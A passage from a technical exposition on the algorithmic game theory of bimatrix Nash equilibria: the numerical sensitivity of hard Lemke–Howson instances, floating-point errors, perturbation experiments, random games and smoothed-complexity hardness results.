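|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −1/3, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/5 | −1, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/7 |
| **Row 2** | −1/5, −1/3 | 1/6, −1/4 | −1/3, −1/5 | 1/4, −1/6 |
| **Row 3** | −1/4, 1/2 | 1/5, 1/3 | −1/2, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/5 |
| **Row 4** | −1/6, −1 | 1/7, −1/2 | −1/4, −1/3 | 1/5, −1/4 |

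Its only equilibrium is x = (35, 45, 15, 1)/96 with y = (45, 35, 1, 15)/96, and Lemke–Howson takes 20 moves to find it when the missing label is 1.

Rounding every payoff to two decimals turns 1/6 into 0.17 and 1/7 into 0.14, and changes no payoff by more than 1/300. The first four moves stay the same, but move 5 picks up label 7 instead of label 4, and the path ends after 14 moves at a different equilibrium, x = (2, 7, 3, 0)/12 with y = (37, 0, 7, 38)/82. The completely mixed equilibrium no longer exists, because player 1 would have to play row 1 with negative probability to make the four columns equally good.

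Apart from the signs and the order of the rows, B is the Hilbert matrix, whose entries are 1/(i + j − 1). This matrix is ill-conditioned, which means that tiny errors in its entries can cause large errors in the solution of a linear system. The condition number, which measures how much relative errors can grow, is about 15,500 for the 4×4 Hilbert matrix and about 1.6 × 10¹³ for the 10×10 one.

Ickstadt and colleagues end their November 2026 paper on equilibrium numbers with a "health warning" about this sensitivity. The payoffs built from the moment curve vary widely in size but must be very accurate, or the game has the wrong number of equilibria and the Lemke–Howson paths are shorter than predicted. The number of digits needed seems to grow in proportion to d, at least for small d. They call cyclic polytopes "numerically brittle", think games built from them are unlikely to arise in practice,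 and do not consider these games ideal for testing algorithms.

### Why a different curve helps only partly

The construction must determine which side of a hyperplane each point of the moment curve lies on. For d+1 points, this depends on a Vandermonde matrix, which has a row (1, t, t², …, tᵈ) for each point. When the values of t are large, the last few columns are nearly proportional, so the matrix is close to one with no inverse.

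Choosing other values of t doesn't solve the problem. *Vandermonde Matrices with Nodes in the Unit Disk and the Large Sieve* (2017) cites a bound by Gautschi and Inglese, which shows that the condition number of the K×K matrix is at least (K − 1)·2ᴷ for any K ≥ 3 positive values of t. This bound is about the points on the curve, so it doesn't directly give the number of digits the payoffs need.

Savani and von Stengel hoped that the trigonometric moment curve might avoid these numerical problems, but left open how accurate its points must be. For d = 6, they used it to obtain the 6×6 game with payoffs of at most three digits. The curve is worth trying because *How Bad Are Vandermonde Matrices?* (2015) shows that Vandermonde matrices typically have exponentially large condition numbers unless the values of t are spread roughly evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane. Evenly spaced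 points on the trigonometric curve correspond to such values.

However, each vertex of P involves only d of the 2d points. The starting vertex 1ᵈ0ᵈ uses the first d, which cover only half the circle. The matrices for such an arc are essentially blocks of neighboring rows and columns of the Fourier matrix. *How exponentially ill-conditioned are contiguous submatrices of the Fourier matrix?* (2020) gives an exponential lower bound on the condition numbers of these blocks, and *On the exponential rate of the condition number of Fourier submatrices* (2026) determines the exact rate of growth for square blocks. Neither paper discusses games, but their results explain why the trigonometric curve would also need more digits as d grows.

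We can compare the two curves at the starting vertex by measuring how far the other d points are from the hyperplane through the first d points. On the moment curve with tᵢ = i, the farthest point is (2d−1 choose d) times as far from the hyperplane as the nearest. If rounding moves the nearest point across the hyperplane, the vertex disappears.

| d | Moment curve: nearest distance relative to farthest | Trigonometric curve, evenly spaced |
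|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 462 | about 1 in 6 |
| 16 | 1 in 300 million | about 1 in 1,400 |

By this measure, the trigonometric curve is much better, though its distances also shrink exponentially. A test by Gatti and colleagues found the opposite. They generated the square games with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, and counted how many vertices of the polytope were missing compared with exact arithmetic:

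| Strategies per player | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment curve | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 29% |
| Trigonometric moment curve | 0% | 64% | 72% | 95% | 92% | 82% |

The losses on the moment curve are roughly what one would expect, because the usual floating-point format stores whole numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵, and the coordinate 23¹² for d = 12 already exceeds that. With 16 strategies, the polytope should have 980,628 vertices, but more than a quarter of a million are missing.

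The losses on the trigonometric curve are harder to explain, because for d = 8 evenly spaced points should leave enough room for ordinary floating-point errors. The way Gatti and colleagues spaced or rounded the points may be responsible, but they don't describe it. Their table is therefore weak evidence against the curve itself, though it shows that switching to this curve doesn't guarantee reliable test games.

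They also write that at least one short path appears as soon as a single vertex is missing. They give no proof, and the loss of a vertex does not by itself imply a short path, because the missing vertex may not lie on any of the paths.

### Rounding while the algorithm runs

Even if the payoffs are exact, a program that pivots with floating-point numbers can leave the correct path. If two of the ratios it compares are almost equal, a rounding error can make it choose the wrong facet. It may then stop at a pair that is not an equilibrium or fail to detect an equilibrium.

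This also happens in games unrelated to cyclic polytopes. Gatti and colleagues ran Lemke–Howson with extended floating-point precision on 100×100 games from the GAMUT collection. The algorithm took a wrong path in 96.1% of the traveler's dilemma games and 22.75% of the war of attrition games. Exact arithmetic avoids such errors, but in their tests it was about 56 times slower on average.

A short run in floating-point arithmetic is therefore no evidence that a hard game has a short path. A program needs exact payoffs and exact pivoting to test the predicted lengths.

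### Why the worst-case result still holds

The theorem that Lemke–Howson can take exponentially many steps still holds when the payoffs must be written accurately. If each payoff needs a number of digits proportional to d, the 2d² payoffs of Γ(d,d) need on the order of d³ digits in total, which is polynomial in d. For d = 100, that is a few million digits, far fewer than the number of steps on even the shortest path.

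The input is even shorter if it can contain fractions. In the version of Γ(d,d) with entries ±1/(d + j − i), no denominator is larger than 2d − 1, so for d = 100 each has at most three digits. Turning these fractions into whole numbers requires a common denominator of roughly e^(2d), which again has a number of digits proportional to d.

The sensitivity matters for a different question, namely whether anyone is likely to meet such a game by accident.

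### Tests on perturbed copies

Gatti and colleagues also changed the hard games' payoffs on purpose. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their method adds a random number between −δ and δ to each payoff and runs Lemke–Howson on the perturbed game. It starts with δ = 1/8 and halves δ after each success. They prove that in an equilibrium of the perturbed game, neither player can gain more than 2δ in the original game by deviating.

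On the 16×16 hard games, Lemke–Howson needed fewer than ten steps even with a perturbation of only 10⁻¹⁰. Without perturbation, the shortest path in Γ(16,16) has 752 moves. In the original game, players could gain only about 10⁻¹² by deviating from the strategies found with the perturbation. The software did not allow perturbations smaller than 10⁻¹⁰, so the tests don't show how small a perturbation must be to preserve the long paths.

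By contrast, the perturbation method did not do well within ten minutes on 15 random 100×100 games with correlated payoffs that other methods had failed to solve. Gatti and colleagues conclude that these games stay hard when perturbed, so their difficulty apparently does not depend on precise payoffs.

Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2013), in *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium*, state more generally that the hard games "become easy when small perturbations are applied". They support this by citing the 2012 tests, which used games with 16 strategies per player, and add no new test or proof. The effect of noise also depends on how the payoffs are scaled. Multiplying a row of B by a positive number leaves the paths unchanged but changes the size of the noise relative to that row, so a rescaled version of the same game could tolerate more noise.

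Nobody has proved that the paths of Γ(d,d) become short once the payoffs leave the stable range, or that they stay long for some larger class of changes. Finding an equilibrium remains PPAD-hard under random noise, according to *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025), so perturbed games would not be easy in general even if every perturbed copy of these games were easy.

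## Does random noise in the payoffs make games easy to solve?

In the tests by Gatti and colleagues, noise of size 10⁻¹⁰ made the 16×16 hard games easy for Lemke–Howson. Noise probably does not do this to every hard game. Unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomized algorithm, some games stay hard even under quite large noise. This matters in practice because real payoffs always contain some error.

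### Games that are all noise

The most favorable case is a game with no structure. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007), in *Nash Equilibria in Random Games*, drew every payoff of an n×n game independently from the same normal or uniform distribution. Each row is then the best response to a given column with probability 1/n, and each column is the best response to a given row with the same probability. Each of the n² pairs of pure strategies is therefore an equilibrium with probability 1/n², so there is one pure equilibrium on average. But the probability that there is none tends to 1/e, or about 37 percent, as n grows.

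If each player may mix two strategies, an equilibrium almost always exists. For any two rows, each column corresponds to a point in the plane whose coordinates are player 2's payoffs from that column against those rows. Two columns can both be best responses to a mixture of the two rows exactly when an edge on the upper right side of the points' convex hull joins them. If E is the average number of such edges, a given pair of columns forms one with probability E/(n choose 2). The matching condition for the rows holds independently with the same probability. Summing over all (n choose 2)² choices of two rows and two columns gives an average of E² equilibria with supports of size two.

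E grows at least as fast as log n for uniform payoffs and √log n for normal ones. Bárány and colleagues also bound the variance and conclude that the probability that a game has no such equilibrium is at most of order 1/log² n for uniform payoffs and 1/log n for normal ones. A search that starts with the smallest supports therefore finds an equilibrium in about n³ log log n time with high probability.

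An algorithm that is fast with high probability can still be slow on average, however. If there is no small equilibrium, the search must fall back on an exponential method such as Lemke–Howson, whose best known bound is about 2.598ⁿ. For the average to be polynomial, the probability of such failures must be roughly 2.598⁻ⁿ or less, and 1/log n is far larger. Searching larger supports of some fixed size improves the bound, but never below order 1/n. According to *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game*, whether an algorithm with polynomial average time exists had been an open question for 20 years.

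That paper answers it for most random games with payoffs 0 and 1, where each payoff is 1 with probability p. If a cell pays both players 1, it is a pure equilibrium. The probability that no such cell exists is

(1 − p²)^(n²) ≤ e^(−p²n²),

which is at most 2.598⁻ⁿ if p is at least 0.977/√n. For most smaller values of p, the algorithm looks for cycles like those in permutation games. Each strategy in the cycle earns 1 against the one before it, and no strategy outside earns 1 against more than one of the cycle's strategies. The strategies in such a cycle always include the supports of an equilibrium. Only small ranges of p near 1/n and 1/√n remain open.

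The evidence for Lemke–Howson on random games is experimental. The average that Codenotti and colleagues measured grows roughly like n⁷, but performance depends heavily on the choice of missing label. With the best label, the algorithm needs about 2.8 steps on average, almost regardless of the size of the game. Codenotti and colleagues therefore cut off each path after about ten steps and try the next label. The total number of steps then grows linearly, and their program solves random 1200×1200 games in under a minute.

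These games are easy partly because the two players' payoffs are independent. When Codenotti and colleagues made them negatively correlated, so that an outcome good for one player tended to be bad for the other, the number of steps rose dramatically, peaking at a correlation of −0.7 for 20×20 games. The equilibria also had larger supports, and cutting off paths was unlikely to help.

### Smoothed complexity

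Results on random games say little about a particular hard game with some noise added to it. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis to study inputs of this kind. The idea is to take the worst possible game, add random noise, and average the running time over the noise alone. The smoothed complexity of an algorithm is

T(n, σ) = max over A, B of E[running time on (A + R, B + S)],

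where A and B are n×n matrices with entries between −1 and 1. The entries of R and S are independent noise, either uniform between −σ and σ or normal with standard deviation σ. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, call the smoothed complexity polynomial if T(n, σ) is at most c·nᵏ/σˡ for some constants c, k and l.

The bound has to grow as σ shrinks, because without noise T(n, σ) is the worst-case running time. When σ is 1/n², the bound grows by only a polynomial factor, but when σ is 2⁻ⁿ, it allows exponential time.

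In 2004 Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity with the shadow-vertex pivot rule. This helped explain why a method with an exponential worst case works so well in practice. Chen and colleagues recall that listeners at talks on smoothed analysis asked about Lemke–Howson, a close relative of the simplex method, more often than about anything else. The results on random games encouraged Spielman and Teng to conjecture, in a 2006 survey, that some algorithm finds an equilibrium of a bimatrix game in polynomial smoothed time.

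### From noisy games to approximate equilibria

An ε-approximate equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Suppose the noise changes no payoff by more than σ, and let (x, y) be an exact equilibrium of the noisy game (A′, B′). Then for every row i of the original game,

(Ay)ᵢ ≤ (A′y)ᵢ + σ ≤ xᵀA′y + σ ≤ xᵀAy + 2σ.

The middle step holds because x is a best response in the noisy game. The other two steps hold because changing each payoff by at most σ changes their average by at most σ. The same argument works for player 2, so any equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-approximate equilibrium of the original game.

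A pair of strategies can be a good approximate equilibrium without being close to an exact one. The rounded version of Γ(4,4) is an example. Rounding changed no payoff by more than 1/300, so the new equilibrium must be a 1/150-approximate equilibrium of the exact game. Player 1 could gain only about 0.0016 in the exact game by switching strategies, and player 2 about 0.0022. But player 2 never plays column 6 in this pair, whereas in the exact game's only equilibrium player 2 plays it with probability greater than 1/3.

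Any fast algorithm for noisy games can also be used to find approximate equilibria of arbitrary games quickly. A program can add noise of size ε/2 to the payoffs, solve the noisy game, and return its solution as an approximate equilibrium of the original game. So if approximate equilibria are hard to find, noise cannot make games easy to solve.

### Why small noise does not help

Chen and colleagues proved that for every constant c > 0, finding an n⁻ᶜ-approximate equilibrium of an n×n game is PPAD-complete. Earlier proofs required errors of at most about 2⁻ⁿ. Those proofs used a grid in two or three dimensions, where each coordinate has many binary digits, and a small error in the game's probabilities could corrupt the last digits. Chen and colleagues used a grid with many dimensions but only eight positions along each axis, which still has exponentially many points. Each coordinate needs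 only three binary digits, so the construction tolerates much larger errors.

Suppose some algorithm had polynomial smoothed complexity. With σ = n⁻ᶜ/2, its average running time would be polynomial in n, and its answers would be n⁻ᶜ-approximate equilibria. Finding these is PPAD-complete, so every problem in PPAD would have a randomized polynomial-time algorithm.

This conclusion is usually written PPAD ⊂ RP, where RP stands for randomized polynomial time. An RP algorithm for a yes-or-no question may use random numbers. It never outputs "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and it outputs "yes" with probability at least 1/2 when the correct answer is "yes". Chen and colleagues also use RP for search problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time. They consider PPAD ⊂ RP unlikely.

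The argument works for every algorithm, so it includes Lemke–Howson. Unless PPAD ⊂ RP, *the smoothed complexity of the Lemke–Howson algorithm is not polynomial*.

If PPAD is not contained in RP, then for every algorithm there are games for which it solves fewer than one in n noisy copies in polynomial time, so a few unlucky draws of the noise don't alone explain the large average running time. If an algorithm solved at least one in n noisy copies of every game in polynomial time, a program could add its own noise, stop any run that took too long, and soon succeed by trying again with new noise.

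### Noise of constant size

This still left open the case of noise that does not shrink as the game grows. Chen, Deng and Teng hoped that such noise would make games easy. In *Computing Nash Equilibria*, one of two papers they merged into the 2007 article, they conjectured a smoothed running time of order n^(k + 1/σᶜ) for some constants c and k, which is polynomial in n for any fixed σ.

The link to approximate equilibria cannot fully settle this conjecture. In 2003 Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed how to find an ε-approximate equilibrium in time n^O(log n/ε²) by trying strategies with small supports. For a fixed ε this is quasipolynomial, which is only slightly slower than polynomial, so if the problem were PPAD-complete for a fixed ε, every problem in PPAD would have a quasipolynomial algorithm.

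Aviad Rubinstein came close to this limit in 2016 by showing that the problem takes about n^(log n) time under a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD. Under this hypothesis, End of the Line on n-bit strings takes about 2ⁿ time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 does not refute the hypothesis, because it saves less than a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Rubinstein's result carries over to games with constant noise, but it left open whether these games take quasipolynomial or exponential time.

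*Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) disproved the conjecture, again assuming that PPAD is not contained in RP. It showed that for some constant ε > 0, the same for all n, finding an exact equilibrium remains PPAD-hard if every payoff receives independent noise between −ε and ε. The noise can have any distribution on this interval.

Their construction starts from a game (P, Q) with b strategies per player whose approximate equilibria are hard to find.

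1. Replace each strategy by ℓ identical copies, so that each player has n = bℓ strategies. With ℓ = 2, for example, a row (3, 1) of P becomes two rows (3, 3, 1, 1). Write P* and Q* for the enlarged matrices.
2. Draw a random n×n matrix Z. Add it to player 1's payoffs and subtract it from player 2's, which amounts to adding a random zero-sum game.
3. Add the noise matrices R and S.

The final payoffs are

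A = P* + Z + R,  B = Q* − Z + S.

### How the noise averages out

If both players mix equally over k strategies, the noise adds the average of k² independent numbers to player 1's expected payoff. This average is typically of size ε/k. The averaging does not shrink the repeated game's own payoffs, because all copies of a strategy have the same payoffs in P*.

However, an equilibrium depends on the noise, so the players may end up using exactly those strategies for which the noise is unusually large. Boodaghians and colleagues therefore bound the effect of the noise for all mixed strategies at once. With high probability,

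|xᵀRy| ≤ C·√log n·(‖x‖ + ‖y‖)

for some constant C and every x and y, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the xᵢ². If x mixes equally over k strategies, then ‖x‖ = 1/√k. The same kind of bound holds for Z. So the random terms matter little as long as both players spread their probabilities widely.

Suppose that ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ are at most n^(−0.2) in every equilibrium of the large game. Adding up the probabilities of all copies of each strategy then turns an equilibrium of that game into an approximate equilibrium of the hard game (P, Q). Otherwise player 1, say, could gain at least b⁻¹⁹ in (P, Q) by switching to some strategy i. In the large game, player 1 could then switch to an equal mixture of the copies of i and gain the same amount from P*, while the random terms would change the payoff by at most about √log n·n^(−0.2).

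Boodaghians and colleagues choose b = n^0.01, so b⁻¹⁹ = n^(−0.19). For large n, this exceeds what the random terms can take away, so the switch would still raise the player's payoff, which is impossible in an equilibrium. Any algorithm that solves the noisy game therefore also finds a b⁻¹⁹-approximate equilibrium of (P, Q), and Chen and colleagues had shown that finding one is PPAD-hard.

### Why small supports had to be excluded

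The argument fails if an equilibrium puts most of its probability on a few strategies, because the noise then does not average out. A different proof could not avoid this problem, because a game with an equilibrium of small, fixed support size is not hard. A program can test all pairs of supports with at most k strategies in about n²ᵏ tests.

Independent noise tends to create equilibria with small supports. For example, if P and Q are constant, then the game with payoff matrices A = P* + R and B = Q* + S is just a random game, and supports of size two almost always suffice for an equilibrium.

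The zero-sum game prevents this. In a zero-sum game, a pure equilibrium is an entry of Z that is largest in its column and smallest in its row. If the entries are independent draws from a continuous distribution, such an entry exists with probability 2n/(2n choose n). For n = 10 this is 20/184,756, or about one in 9,200. By contrast, a 10×10 game with independent payoffs for the two players has a pure equilibrium about 67 percent of the time.

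To rule out all small supports, Boodaghians and colleagues add the two players' equilibrium conditions. In any equilibrium (x, y), every row i and column j must satisfy

xᵀ(A + B)y ≥ (Ay)ᵢ + (Bᵀx)ⱼ.

Z cancels on the left side of the inequality, because what one player gains from it the other loses, but it does not cancel on the right. If the supports are small, most copies of each strategy lie outside them, and the payoffs of these copies depend on entries of Z that had no influence on x and y. With so many copies, some row i almost certainly does unusually well against y, and some column j does unusually well against x. Both can be copies of strategies that do at least as well in (P, Q) as the current mixtures, so the contribution of (P, Q) to the right side is at least as large as its contribution to the left. The inequality then fails unless the noise adds enough to the left side, which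 it cannot do if ε is small enough.

With high probability, every equilibrium therefore has supports of more than n^0.96 strategies. But an equilibrium could still put most of the probability on a few of them. If y did this, the random part of player 1's payoffs would depend mainly on a few columns, so it would differ noticeably between copies of the same strategy. But all rows in player 1's support must earn the same total payoff, and copies earn the same from P*. This contradiction gives the bound of n^(−0.2) on ‖y‖, and the same argument works for ‖x‖.

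The lower bound on the supports requires no assumption about PPAD, and it holds for any P and Q, even if all their entries are zero. So a search that tries small supports first takes time exponential in n^0.96 on nearly all noisy copies of a random zero-sum game, although linear programming solves the game quickly without the noise.

The noise can even be much larger than the payoffs of the hard game. The proof still works if P and Q are divided by a small power of n, because repetition compensates for their smaller size.

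However, all of this concerns very large games. Since b = n^0.01, a game with only two strategies per player becomes one with 2¹⁰⁰. This increase is polynomial, so it is small enough for a proof of PPAD-hardness, but it doesn't show at what size noisy games become hard in practice. Boodaghians and colleagues also do not calculate a value for ε.

### Algorithms that benefit from noise

These theorems rule out polynomial time, but noise could still speed up an exponential algorithm. The November 2026 version of *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* proves speedups of this kind. For two players with n strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1, it assumes that for every pair of mixed strategies, the joint probability density of all the pure strategies' payoffs is at most M²ⁿ, where M is a constant. This bound means that no small range of payoff values is very likely.

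One way to satisfy this assumption is to subtract a random penalty from each pure strategy's payoffs, using the same number across a whole row of A or a whole column of B. This requires only 2n random numbers, whereas independent noise in every payoff would require 2n².

The algorithm looks for an ε-approximate equilibrium, where ε is now the desired accuracy. For each pair of supports, it proceeds as follows:

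1. Cover the mixed strategies that use these supports with a coarse grid.
2. Keep a grid point only if all strategies in the supports earn nearly the same payoff there and no other strategy earns much more.
3. Replace each remaining point by nearby points of a grid with half the spacing, make the test twice as strict, and repeat until the accuracy is ε.

A grid point near an exact equilibrium always passes, so the algorithm cannot miss every solution. Let r be the number of payoff ties that an equilibrium with these supports requires. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of grid points by about 2ʳ. With random payoffs, each tie is also about half as likely to pass the stricter test, which divides the fraction of points that pass by about 2ʳ. The two effects cancel, so the expected number of points that pass stays roughly the same from one grid to the next. In total, the algorithm needs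 2^O(n)·log(1/ε) payoff computations on average.

This is compatible with the hardness theorems because 2^O(n) is still exponential. Seeking only an approximate equilibrium makes little difference, since high accuracy increases this algorithm's running time by only a factor of log(1/ε).

The result is no real improvement for bimatrix games, because support enumeration and Lemke–Howson already find an exact equilibrium in 2^O(n) time without any noise. It gives a modest improvement for games with three or more players. For a constant number of players, an earlier method takes 2^O(n) time multiplied by a polynomial in log(1/ε), and the new bound replaces that polynomial with log(1/ε).

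The bound is much weaker when every payoff has independent noise. If a player mixes equally over n strategies, averaging shrinks the noise in the opponent's expected payoffs by a factor of √n. Boodaghians and colleagues use the same averaging. The smaller noise makes near-ties more likely, and the bound for two players grows to n^O(n), which is worse than testing all of the roughly 4ⁿ pairs of supports.

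The paper also studies the homotopy method, which starts from a simple function with a known fixed point, gradually deforms it into the function of interest, and follows the path of the fixed point. The analysis covers smooth functions on an n-dimensional ball, with a small random linear function and a random constant as the noise. With probability at least 1 − p, the method finds an ε-approximate solution in time 2^O(n)·(1/ε), multiplied by a polynomial in 1/p. Earlier work had shown that the path leads to a solution but had not bounded the time for general smooth functions.

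The homotopy method follows a smooth curve using derivatives, whereas Lemke–Howson moves along the edges of polytopes. The bound on the curve's length therefore does not limit the number of Lemke–Howson moves.

### Games whose equilibria barely move

Besides adding random noise, another way to define a game that does not depend on precise payoffs is to require that its equilibria stay almost the same whenever the payoffs change slightly. Boodaghians and colleagues cite a 2017 result of Balcan and Braverman that equilibria of these perturbation-stable games can be found efficiently.

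Stability in this sense is a condition on a game's equilibria, and it partly conflicts with the requirement that the game stay hard under noise. A game that stays hard under noise must have equilibria that are sensitive to the noise, since otherwise the result for stable games would apply. This sensitivity is plausible in the construction of Boodaghians and colleagues, because the noise determines which of the many copies of a strategy are slightly better than the others.

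The explicit hard games are not stable either, at least under changes of the size tested so far. Rounding the payoffs of Γ(4,4) shifted 38 percent of player 2's probability to other columns. The rounding also shortened the game's path for missing label 1, so this instability does not make the game noise-resistant.

### What the theorems leave open about the explicit games

If PPAD is not contained in RP, noise-resistant hard games exist, but the proofs don't identify any, as is true of PPAD-completeness proofs in general. The explicit games of Savani and von Stengel have long paths regardless of this assumption, but the proof covers only payoffs within the stable range.

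Smoothed complexity is a maximum over all games, so it can be exponential because of other games even if a little noise makes every copy of Γ(d,d) easy to solve. The smoothed-complexity theorems therefore imply nothing about the length of Lemke–Howson paths on noisy copies of Γ(d,d) or Γ(d,2d).

The proof by Boodaghians and colleagues would not show that the Lemke–Howson paths stay long if Γ(d,d) were used as the game (P, Q) in their construction. It shows that an equilibrium of the noisy game yields an approximate equilibrium of (P, Q), which need not be hard to find for Γ(d,d), since the full supports give the exact equilibrium at once. The proof also does not relate the Lemke–Howson paths of the large game to those of the small one. To show that long paths survive noise, one would have to follow the paths themselves on polytopes whose combinatorial types change with the noise.
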